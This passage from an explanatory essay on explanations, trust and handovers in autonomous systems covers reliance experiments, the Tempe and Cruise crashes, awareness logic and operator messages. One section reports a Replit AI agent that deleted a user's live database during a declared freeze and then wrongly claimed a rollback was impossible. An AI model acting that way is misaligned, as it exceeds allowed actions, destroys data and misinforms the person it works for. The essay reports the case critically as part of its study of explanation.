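(Winikoff gives the two medians for full explanations in one order in one passage and in the opposite order in another. They are the lowest in either case.)

Participants trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind changed trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none. Participants also didn't consistently prefer the version that led to more trust. When they compared the two side by side at the end, they favoured the contrastive one in two situations, the full one in two, and neither in two. The groups gave similar ratings for quality and level of detail. Contrastive explanations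 improved people's sense of understanding in only one situation, which could easily be chance.

Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. He also mentions an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Kaptein's group wondered whether this was because of information that people already had.

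The wording of the explanations suggests further reasons why people preferred the full version to the contrastive one in two situations. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake, but it leaves out the fact that the first side was done. When the drone flew to a charging station, the contrastive explanation was that it had not yet reached the station, which leaves out its low battery. Winikoff attributes the pancake result to the choice of foil, the alternative the user is assumed to have expected, and the same diagnosis fits the drone. He proposes letting users name the alternative they expected.

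The six full explanations consisted of beliefs and goals without any preferences, a combination that ranked near the bottom in the bus-ticket survey. In two of the drone situations, the full explanation also included a task of guiding a rescuer, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies. So the trial is good evidence against reciting every belief and goal, but it didn't test the best explanations the method can produce.

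A more basic limit of the trial is that both machines acted correctly in every situation. More trust was therefore always the right response, and the trial can't show whether an explanation would help anyone notice a mistake.

### Deciding who was at fault

An experiment on driving measured how well people judged traffic scenes, rather than their liking or trust. In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues showed 101 people sequences of pictures in which a self-driving car met other traffic, sometimes with a collision or a near miss. Omeiza (2022) describes the design in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. Each of four groups saw one kind of caption: why the car acted, why it did not act otherwise, what would happen in other circumstances, or merely what it did. The participants then viewed further scenes without captions and had to recognise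 broken traffic rules and identify who had broken them.

According to Winikoff's summary, people who read the contrastive captions understood the car's actions no better than those who read plain reasons, but they were significantly better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss. This makes sense, since blame usually depends on what somebody should have done instead.

The wording may account for part of the benefit. In one near miss, the plain description is that the car stopped to avoid a green vehicle. The contrastive caption is that the car can't continue because a vehicle came out of a side road, and it adds the rule that such vehicles must give way, so readers learn the rule as well as the contrast. The experiment also doesn't show how people fare when a car gives a wrong explanation, because the researchers wrote the captions themselves from a template.

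### More agreement or better judgement

If the robot is right 90% of the time, a nurse who accepts everything it does will also be right 90% of the time, without judging anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. To measure them, an experiment has to include wrong advice and count the responses to it separately.

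A study of explanations has to record what people do, because the trust they report is only a rough guide to how they act. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice in 69.9% of cases without explanations and 74.6% with them. They rejected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. So the explanations mainly made people agree with the advice more often. This raised their overall accuracy by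 about three percentage points because the advice was usually right. More agreement would have lowered accuracy if the advice had usually been wrong. Accepting all the advice would have given 75% accuracy, higher than the best group's 66.9%.

Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the car's specifications. This made them more likely to follow correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice, which they did 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. They took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. Hospital staff could easily make the same mistake. If the delivery robot displays two matching spill reports, they will probably feel surer, even if both reports came through the same smeared lens.

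Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could hardly check the answers for themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong.

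| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the reasoning text helped as much as the two-sided arguments did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments truly helped. With two-sided arguments, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, which is worthwhile where a wrong answer is dangerous. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged just four wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could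 be chance.

Their most worrying result came from asking participants to rate whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, at 83%, although a different model had written them afterwards, and the reasoning text that DeepSeek R1 had produced did worst, at 56.5%. People evidently can't tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one by reading it, so a hospital can't survey its nurses instead of running the tests in the previous section.

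Other experiments also give little reason to think that explanations alone help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises one in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when sources were given or when wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. In another experiment, with 400 people, researchers tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and some people grew more confident after a bad decision. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance and adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite research suggesting that what matters is whether people can check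 a claim for themselves.

That may be why the results differed between the exam problems and the used cars. A reader who knows some mathematics can catch a bad step in a solution, but needs to be familiar with the market to dispute a claim about a car's price.

### Choices a designer can defend

On a routine trip, the delivery robot should stay quiet but give people a way to ask for an explanation. It should speak up when it fails, refuses an order or does something the person nearby wouldn't expect. Its first message should be short and give the circumstance, the intention and the comparison that decided its choice: "Possible spill by the lift. I'm taking the detour, which adds ten minutes. Driving through a spill would be much worse." If the nurse wants to know more, she should be able to ask about the alternative she had in mind.

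Mentioning the lift lets her go and look. The designer should prefer facts that staff can check over facts that only sound convincing, and should disclose when two reports depend on the same camera. For someone deciding whether to overrule the robot, the message should include the reasons against the robot's choice. Here, the floor is probably dry, with only about a one in three chance of a spill. The evidence for two-sided explanations is still limited, but these figures are already in the decision record and are easy to show. An investigator who has to assign responsibility needs the contrastive version, which gives the rule that applied and the action that would have followed it.

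Before adopting any of these messages, the hospital should test them on staff with a mix of sound detours and mistaken ones, such as a detour round a freshly polished floor. It should compare the share of each kind that staff accept with and without the message. A message that widens the gap between the two shares is helping staff judge the robot, even if they give it a lower rating, while one that raises both equally has only made them more agreeable.

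## When the system's picture of the world is wrong or incomplete

The delivery robot can give a nurse a short, faithful reason for an action that was still a mistake, because its beliefs did not match the hospital. Some of these mistakes are easy to see in the explanation, and others leave no trace in it. Suppose the robot has four bad trips:

| What went wrong | The robot's explanation | What gives the mistake away |
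|---|---|---|
| It was unsure, took the detour, and the floor was dry | "There was about a one in three chance of a spill" | The number shows the doubt |
| It took polish for water | "The floor was wet" | Anyone who has seen the floor can object |
| It ignored the cleaners' message of 09:30 that the floor was dry | "The floor was wet, as the camera reported at 09:14" | The time is old, and the message is in the record |
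| Cleaners mopped up after a dropped jug but left broken glass, which cut a tyre | "The floor was dry" | Nothing |

When the robot reports its doubt, the nurse knows how far to trust it, and a detour that proves unnecessary was still a sensible precaution. The mistake is harder to catch when the robot ignores the cleaners, because the floor really was wet at 09:14. Somebody has to notice the time, or find the cleaners' message in the decision record and ask why it had no effect. In the broken glass case, the robot's explanation is accurate, since the floor was dry, the robot believed it was dry, and it took the corridor for that reason. Its program had no entry for glass, so no faithful explanation could have mentioned any.

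Designers decide where such gaps lie, usually without meaning to. Rakow treats the set of beliefs a system can form as a design decision. The self-driving car described earlier, which misjudges colours at a distance, can represent another car that is fast or slow, a junction in one of two places, and a road up to six squares long, but not a cyclist. In the later work on relevance, Rakow accepts that no model of the world will match reality and leaves robustness against the unknown to future research.

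### Why a system cannot list what it is missing

The robot's problem with the glass is what logicians call unawareness, which *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Economists often count an agent as aware of something if it knows it, or knows that it does not know it. By this test, a robot that has marked the west corridor as "unknown" is aware that there might be a spill there. But it is unaware of glass, because it doesn't know whether there is any and cannot represent that it doesn't know.

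Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, built this into a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. The central definition is

explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness.

An agent implicitly believes a statement if the statement is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Awareness is separate, and depends on whether the agent can represent the statement at all. Every situation the delivery robot plans for is free of broken glass, so it implicitly believes that there is no glass in the corridor and drives accordingly. It cannot represent glass, so it does not believe this explicitly, and nobody can find the belief in its store, question it or delete it. Many of the assumptions built into a program are like this, such as the robot's assumption that every floor will bear its weight.

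Even a careful designer can't have the robot report which specific concepts it lacks. To record "I have no concept of broken glass", the robot would have to store a statement about broken glass. It would then have the concept, and the statement would be false. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) gives the formal version, which is that nobody can explicitly know that they are unaware of a particular event.

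A system can still know that it is missing something. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help, but cannot name them. Earlier logics of awareness could not express this, so Halpern and Rêgo added the phrase "there is some statement such that". With it, an agent can know that there is some statement it is unaware of, even though there is no particular statement it knows it is unaware of. The delivery robot could hold the same general belief about hospital hazards. Because the belief would be true on every trip, it could justify general caution but could not help the robot choose between two corridors.

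Other people can often name what a system has failed to consider. In Schipper's main example, the owner of a firm knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off its $100 shares, and a buyer knows of a possible invention that would add $20. Each knows what the other has missed but can't name what they have missed themselves. A system can also list what it is aware of, since in the logic of *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) an agent always explicitly knows what it is aware of. The hospital can therefore print every concept in the robot's program and ask porters and cleaners what is missing, and a cleaner would probably think of broken glass quickly.

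### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system had recorded. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

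| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
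| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects of that type. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally follows the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored its earlier positions and treated it as new. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but each time her label changed, the system treated her as a stationary object with no earlier positions. If the label lasted until the next reading, the system predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic.

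At 2.5 seconds before impact, a faithful explanation of why the car was keeping its speed would have been that there was a bicycle in the next lane, and that it would stay there because bicycles usually follow their lane. The label "bicycle" and that prediction did produce the plan, but one second later the woman was partly in the car's lane.

The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 243 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 45 miles per hour. It needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake. The system recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. An honest explanation at that moment would have been, "I am waiting in case this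 is a false alarm." After that second, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The method described earlier, deleting one belief and running the choice again, would have missed the main fault because the woman's previous positions were already missing from the beliefs behind the prediction. An investigator would have had to restore them and see whether the prediction changed. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes.

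This was only partly a case of unawareness. The NTSB concludes that the design did not consider jaywalkers, but the system had the concept of a pedestrian and could sometimes predict that one would cross away from a crosswalk, provided that it kept the same label for the pedestrian and could measure their speed. Because it held a false belief about what the woman was, it could not use the knowledge that would have helped. The software was also only one factor. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety culture.

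### San Francisco, 2023: a collision on the wrong side

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her, stopped for a fraction of a second, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise filed the resulting investigation with its California regulator (Cruise, 2024). It consists of a report that Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent.

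Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. The car then moved a second time because of how its system classified the impact. After a collision, the system estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, and chose its response accordingly. It located the pedestrian with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Just before impact, the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the system concluded that something had hit the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but for what it took to be a side impact, it pulled over to the outermost lane.

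The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the system believed it still had to move. Its honest explanation would have been, "Something hit my side, and I am not yet in the outermost lane, so I am pulling over." Both beliefs produced the movement, and both were false. Correcting either one would have kept the car where it was.

Pulling over was a reasonable rule, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. But neither the rule nor the list of four possible positions allowed for a person under the car. The system briefly detected the pedestrian's legs during the second movement but did not track them or recognise what they were. Exponent remarks that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Sensing that something was wrong would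 be enough to make such a driver stop and check, even without a theory of what had happened. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, according to a document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The company stated that a car with the new version would have stayed still.

The company's own explanations also left out the second movement. Cruise staff planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole accident without describing what happened. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly, and that nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California then suspended the company's permit. Cruise should have told officials about the dragging as well as showing them the video.

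### A deleted database and a confident answer

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted his live database (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that he could not restore the data.

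The agent was wrong to call a rollback impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had made this claim and that the rollback then worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide explained that returning to an earlier checkpoint also reverses database changes. The agent could have learned this from the guide.

For the two cars, investigators could check an imagined explanation against recorded labels and predictions. For the deletion, the public accounts contain only what the agent wrote afterwards, and as the section on testing explained, a language model may write a plausible reason instead of the real one. The agent may have written "panic" only because people usually use that word for this kind of mistake. If the empty queries did prompt the deletion, an honest explanation might have been, "The queries returned nothing, so I took the database to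 be empty and saw nothing to lose." The agent would then have taken a lack of results to mean a lack of data, as under the closed-world assumption. Even if that explanation were faithful, the agent would still have broken the freeze and destroyed the data.

The advice about recovery is easier to reconstruct. If the agent's text reflected what it believed, the honest version was, "I believe that a rollback does not cover the database, but I have not tried one or read the guide." This would still have been wrong about the database, but Lemkin would have known that the agent hadn't checked, and he could have tried the rollback at once. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a fix that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, which is to separate the development database from the live one automatically.

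Builders can measure how often a model guesses when it should admit ignorance. They give it a set of questions, take the ones it did not answer correctly, and calculate the share to which it gave a definite answer.

A model with a low guessing rate doesn't necessarily know more. Suppose one model cannot answer 200 of 1,000 questions and guesses on 60% of those, while another cannot answer 600 and guesses on 5%. The first gives 800 right answers and 120 wrong ones, and the second gives 400 right and 30 wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and it can do a lot after a database has been deleted. Testing with general facts is not enough, because Lemkin's question was about the state of his own system. Builders should also ask their agents questions that the agents could answer by checking the system, and count how often they check.

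### Seeing the knife and still looking for it

An agent can also receive the right information and fail to use it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs a knife in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent reads that there is a knife on the table in front of it, then writes that it still needs to find one and goes searching. The researchers found that this kind of neglect was the main reason agents failed, whether they had only instructions or had special training.

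Wang and colleagues collected 100 such cases from trained agents to find out what happens to the belief. They added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" as its next word. They then subtracted the model's lean when it saw the question without the history, since it tends to answer "yes" to some questions whatever the facts. Before the action, the agents had no strong view. After the action but before its result arrived, they had a strong and false belief about what the result would be. Once they had read the result, the belief moved slightly towards the truth, but they still leaned towards the wrong answer. The researchers call this belief inertia.

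They then added a true description of the situation to the history. The agents' beliefs became correct and the agents completed many more tasks, so they could reason well enough once they had the right belief. But the description may have contained more than the observation the agents had ignored, so some of the improvement could have come from extra information.

Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the model write three short texts before each action: the result it expected from its last action, whether the new observation matches that expectation, and a revised summary of the situation. If the delivery robot worked this way, it might write that it expected to find the corridor wet, that the cleaners report it dry, and that it now believes it is dry. An investigator could also read the mismatch in the log. Oddly, according to the paper's formula, the model already has the new observation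 when it writes its expectation, so it could adjust the expectation to fit.

The method raised success rates in all the main tests, which covered three simulated worlds. The average gain was 6.8 percentage points on familiar kinds of task and 9.2 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the gain came from small models trained to use the method, which improved by 10.4 points on average. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that received only instructions, improved by 3.3. When that model already wrote out its reasoning before acting, adding the method raised its success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks only from 47.6% to 49.8%. Asking it to reflect several times instead produced more text but a success rate of 46.3%, so extra thinking alone did not help. For one small model, the method also cut the text processed per task by about a quarter, because a summary replaced the long history.

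These results are good evidence that agents should compare what they expected with what they found. The evidence is weaker for the best models of late 2026, which the researchers did not test. Wang and colleagues also warn that the method depends on clear observations. In their worlds, every observation was an accurate sentence. Each false alarm would mislead a robot that revised its beliefs after every camera reading.

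### Checking assumptions and comparing sensors

Ordinary code can make the same kind of comparison. An assumption monitor is a small program that checks an assumption behind the system's plans while the system runs. The delivery robot's plans assume that its wheels turn at the commanded speed, that the map is right and that the detour takes about ten minutes. The assumptions behind a safety proof, such as correct sensors, are a good starting list of what to monitor.

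A check of this kind finally stopped the Cruise car. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the system responded by stopping immediately, although it had no concept of a person under the car. A monitor can catch a hazard that nobody listed if the hazard disturbs something the monitor measures. But this one reacted about four seconds after the car had begun to move again, and it could have contributed only one fact to an explanation, that a wheel was turning oddly.

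In Tempe, a monitor could have tracked the labels the system gave the object. Real objects do not turn from a vehicle into something else and back several times in about a second. A rule to slow down whenever an object's label keeps changing would have applied well before the emergency, without the system having to identify the object.

Such rules are only useful if people can tolerate the false alarms. When real faults are rare, most alarms will be false, as with the first spill report, and staff may start to ignore them. Uber introduced its one-second delay to address the same problem. A monitor should therefore start with a reaction that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as driving more slowly, and trigger a sudden stop only when the evidence is strong.

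Disagreement between sensors is another warning sign, but Bayes' rule can hide it. If one of the robot's detectors reports a spill and an independent one gives an all-clear, the probability returns to 0.05, its value before either reading. A single disagreement means little, because with the error rates used so far, the two detectors disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of trips, whether or not there is a spill. But if they disagree on 50 trips out of 100, one of them is probably broken, or the floor has something on it that neither was built to recognise. To detect this, the program has to count disagreements instead of storing only the final probability.

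Sensor readings can agree and still be wrong or incomplete. Two readings through the same smeared lens agree because they share a fault, and two good spill detectors will both report no spill on a floor covered with broken glass. Different kinds of sensors help more, if the program compares their readings. A camera on the left side of the Cruise car had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, but the system based its assessment of the collision on the lidar's tracking.

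### Unknowns, second looks and operating ranges

A program can also have an explicit value for "unknown". The Uber system had a label for unknown objects, which made matters worse because the system treated them as if they would not move. An unknown value protects people only if the program plans cautiously when using it. For a self-driving car, that means planning for an unknown object to do anything that known objects do.

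The delivery robot could go further and reserve some probability for problems that nobody has listed. Suppose that, in the hospital's records, one corridor trip in 100 goes wrong for a reason not on the robot's list, with an average delay of 200 minutes. This adds 2 minutes to the expected time for the corridor, which rises from 5 to 7 minutes before any spill report. The detour still takes 10, though it needs a similar allowance. The allowance makes the robot a little more careful everywhere, but it is based on past surprises and may be a poor guide to the next one.

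Reducing ignorance is better than allowing for it. Lemkin's agent could have read the guide, and the Tempe car could have slowed down to gain time for more readings. In the earlier spill example, a second reading was worth up to about three minutes of the robot's time. But that calculation considers only the possibilities on the robot's list, and a second reading will never reveal glass. Sending a photograph to a person might reveal it, because the person can notice things that nobody asked about. Any action the system takes to gather information also has to be safe if its beliefs are wrong. For example, creeping forward to get a better view makes sense at a blind corner, but it would be dangerous if someone were under the car.

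Finally, designers can state an operating range, the conditions under which the system may act by itself. The delivery robot might be allowed to work alone only on three floors of the hospital, in level corridors, and during hours when cleaners are on duty. Outside that range, it would stop and call a person. Stating the range turns some unstated assumptions into conditions that the program can check. It also lets the robot explain honestly why it refused a task, for example by saying "I have not been approved for ramps."

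The Tempe crash shows the weakness of a range defined by place. Uber's software would drive the car only within an area the company had mapped in advance. The crash happened inside that area, on a route Uber's test cars had already driven about 50,000 times. The map described the road correctly, but the system was not ready for a person crossing away from a crosswalk. A useful range has to cover how people behave as well as where the system is, and the system must be able to detect when a condition no longer holds. Even then, designers can only write conditions for situations they have thought of.

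When somebody discovers a missing concept, adding the word to the program is the easy part. If the hospital adds the concept of broken glass, the robot also needs a way to detect it, a plan for avoiding it and a penalty for driving over it, and engineers have to repeat their safety checks. They will also want to know how often the robot encountered broken glass before. They can't learn this from a record that contains only "floor dry", but they can search the stored camera images for glass, even though the robot had no concept of it at the time.

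## Handing the decision to a person

The delivery robot stops and calls a person when it is outside its operating range. It may also need help inside that range, for example with a floor that an operator could judge from a photograph. Passing a decision from the system to a person, called a handover, takes time, and the person may decide wrongly. Designers therefore have to work out when the robot should ask for help, what it should tell the operator, and what it should do while it waits.

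### When to ask

| Trigger | Example | What a person can add |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | One spill report puts the probability of a spill at 0.32 | An operator can look at a photograph |
| No applicable plan | The corridor is wet and a bed blocks the detour | A porter can move the bed |
| Vetoed action | The safety layer rejects every route | Someone can check the belief behind the veto |
| Violated assumption | The wheels slip on a floor that the robot believes is dry | Someone can find out what is on the floor |
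| Reserved choice | The only open route runs through an isolation ward | A nurse has the authority to allow it |

Earlier systems mostly used a single trigger for handing a decision to a person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes some that did so whenever they were uncertain, some when a mistake could cause serious harm, and some when they lacked the ability to decide. Others compared the expected benefit of asking with that of acting alone.

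After a single veto, a program can try its next option instead of handing the decision to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a programming agent that works this way when editing files and running commands on a user's computer. An automated check reviews each action. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

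When a choice is reserved for a person, the robot has to ask even if it is certain of the answer. Scerri and colleagues let users of their office assistants reserve choices on a form. Some users forbade their assistant to move meetings to lunchtime, and some forbade it to act alone in situations where they knew they would always answer its questions. The assistants also avoided any earlier step that might lead to a forbidden situation. If only a nurse may let the delivery robot into the isolation ward, and no nurse is available at night, the robot should not set out then on a trip that could end at that door.

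### What a question costs

Suppose the robot has received one spill report and an operator is on duty. Asking delays the robot by 4 minutes while the operator reads the message, looks at the photograph and answers. Suppose also that the operator misjudges the corridor 5% of the time, whether it is wet or dry, and that the robot follows the operator's answer. As before, the detour counts as a loss of 10 minutes and driving through a spill as a loss of 100.

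After one report, the odds of a spill are 9 to 19, so out of 28 such trips, 9 have a spill and 19 have a dry floor.

If there is a spill, the operator sends the robot on the detour 95% of the time and into the spill 5% of the time:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 minutes.

If the floor is dry, the operator lets the robot drive on 95% of the time and sends it on a needless detour 5% of the time:

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes.

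The average over the 28 trips is

(9 × 14.5 + 19 × 0.5) ÷ 28 = 5 minutes,

and adding the 4 minutes for asking gives 9. The detour costs 10, so the robot should ask.

Now suppose that the message is poor. It might read "Corridor or detour?" without giving the place, so that the operator sometimes looks at the wrong stretch of floor and makes mistakes 15% of the time. The cost becomes 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 23.5 minutes with a spill and 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 minutes without one. The average is

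(9 × 23.5 + 19 × 1.5) ÷ 28 ≈ 8.6 minutes,

or 12.6 with the 4 minutes for asking. The robot should take the detour without calling anyone.

Only the explanation differs between the two cases. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if the operator's error rate is below about 8%, so a hospital that wants its robots to ask for help has to check that operators who read its messages err less often than that. It can send someone to look at the floor after a sample of the calls. The robot's later experience isn't enough, because when an operator sends the robot on the detour, nobody learns whether the corridor was dry.

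The same calculation shows why doubt alone is a poor trigger:

| Probability of a spill | Drive on | Detour | Ask, 5% errors | Ask, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.32 | 32 | 10 | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.81 | 81 | 10 | 15.8 | 23.3 |

When the probability is 0.50, the robot should take the detour without asking, even though it is most unsure at that point. The detour is safe and causes little delay, and the operator would probably choose it anyway about half the time. Asking a careful operator is worthwhile only when the probability is between about 0.05 and 0.39, and asking a badly informed one only when it is between 0.07 and 0.20. Designers should therefore set the limit for asking by comparing how many minutes each option would lose, and recalculate it whenever those figures change.

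The robot may also have a quicker source of information than a person. With a second, independent detector, its expected loss was 6.8 minutes plus the time for the reading, so using the detector is better than asking the operator if the reading takes less than about two minutes. After the reading, the probability is either 0.05 or 0.81, and asking isn't worthwhile in either case.

These figures include only the robot's delay. The hospital should add something for each interruption, because an operator who looks after thirty robots has other work to do.

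### The handover message

The operator has not followed the trip and may be looking at another robot's screen. This message gives the essentials:

```
Robot 7 to duty operator, 09:14:22

Observed     One spill report, front camera, 09:14:20 (photo attached)
Believed     Spill in the corridor by the lift: about 1 in 3
             Detour open: yes, checked 09:12
Options      Drive on: no delay if dry, about 100 min if there is a spill
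             Detour: 10 min
Not settled  Whether the bright patch is water or polish
Time         Please answer by 09:18. If I hear nothing, I take the detour.
Meanwhile    Parked by the lift, clear of the corridor
```

Without the figure of one in three, the operator might take the question itself as a sign that the floor is wet. The operator also needs the unsettled point to know what to look for in the photograph, and the deadline to know what will happen if nobody answers.

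Most of this follows a model that researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed for people who supervise military robots. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, took it partly from the BDI agent and partly from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first perceive the things around them, then understand what these mean together, and then predict what will happen next. Chen and colleagues divide what a system should display into three levels:

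- **Level 1:** its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- **Level 2:** its reasons for that action, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain these predictions are.

In the robot's message, the parking place and the planned detour belong to level 1, the spill report to level 2, and the delays and the one-in-three chance to level 3. The model leaves out the deadline, which a handover needs because the robot cannot wait forever.

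Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result. The robot's message would shrink to "Taking the detour in one minute, 10 minutes' delay. Stop me if the floor by the lift is dry." That seems sensible, but nobody had tested it when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the evidence for Australia's defence department in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

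### Experiments with the three levels

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct a simulated group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first display showed only the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also showed the agent's uncertainty, such as about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because the agent had not taken into account information such as the commander's intentions.

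Bhaskara gives the results:

| What the display contained | Accepted right recommendations | Rejected wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| The plans | about 76% | about 55% |
| The plans and the reasons | 87% | 67% |
| The plans, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons helped with both correct and mistaken recommendations. Stating the uncertainty made almost no difference when the agent was right, but it made people much more likely to reject its mistakes. People became better at judging the recommendations, whereas in the trust experiments described earlier, explanations often just made them agree more. This is probably because participants had information the agent lacked and could see from its reasons where that information mattered. A hospital operator who can see the photograph, or who knows when the cleaners came, is in a similar position.

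With five right recommendations and three wrong ones, these percentages mean that people made the wrong choice in about 32% of missions when they saw only the plans, and in about 14% when they saw everything. That 18-point drop is bigger than the difference between a good and a bad message in the robot's case. The figures don't apply directly to a hospital, because the tasks are too different, but they make it plausible that the wording of a message can decide whether a handover is worthwhile. Mercado and colleagues also found that the fuller displays did not slow people down or increase their workload.

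Later studies were less consistent. In a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, people again performed best with the fullest display but this time took longer to answer, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model. Bhaskara adds that the early report of the study lacked the statistics needed to tell whether the improvement was more than chance, and that people found the fullest display the least usable.

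Selkowitz and colleagues tested four displays for a simulated robot that carries a squad's supplies. People understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its actions better when the display included the robot's own predictions. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain. The differences were fairly small, and the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the reasoning.

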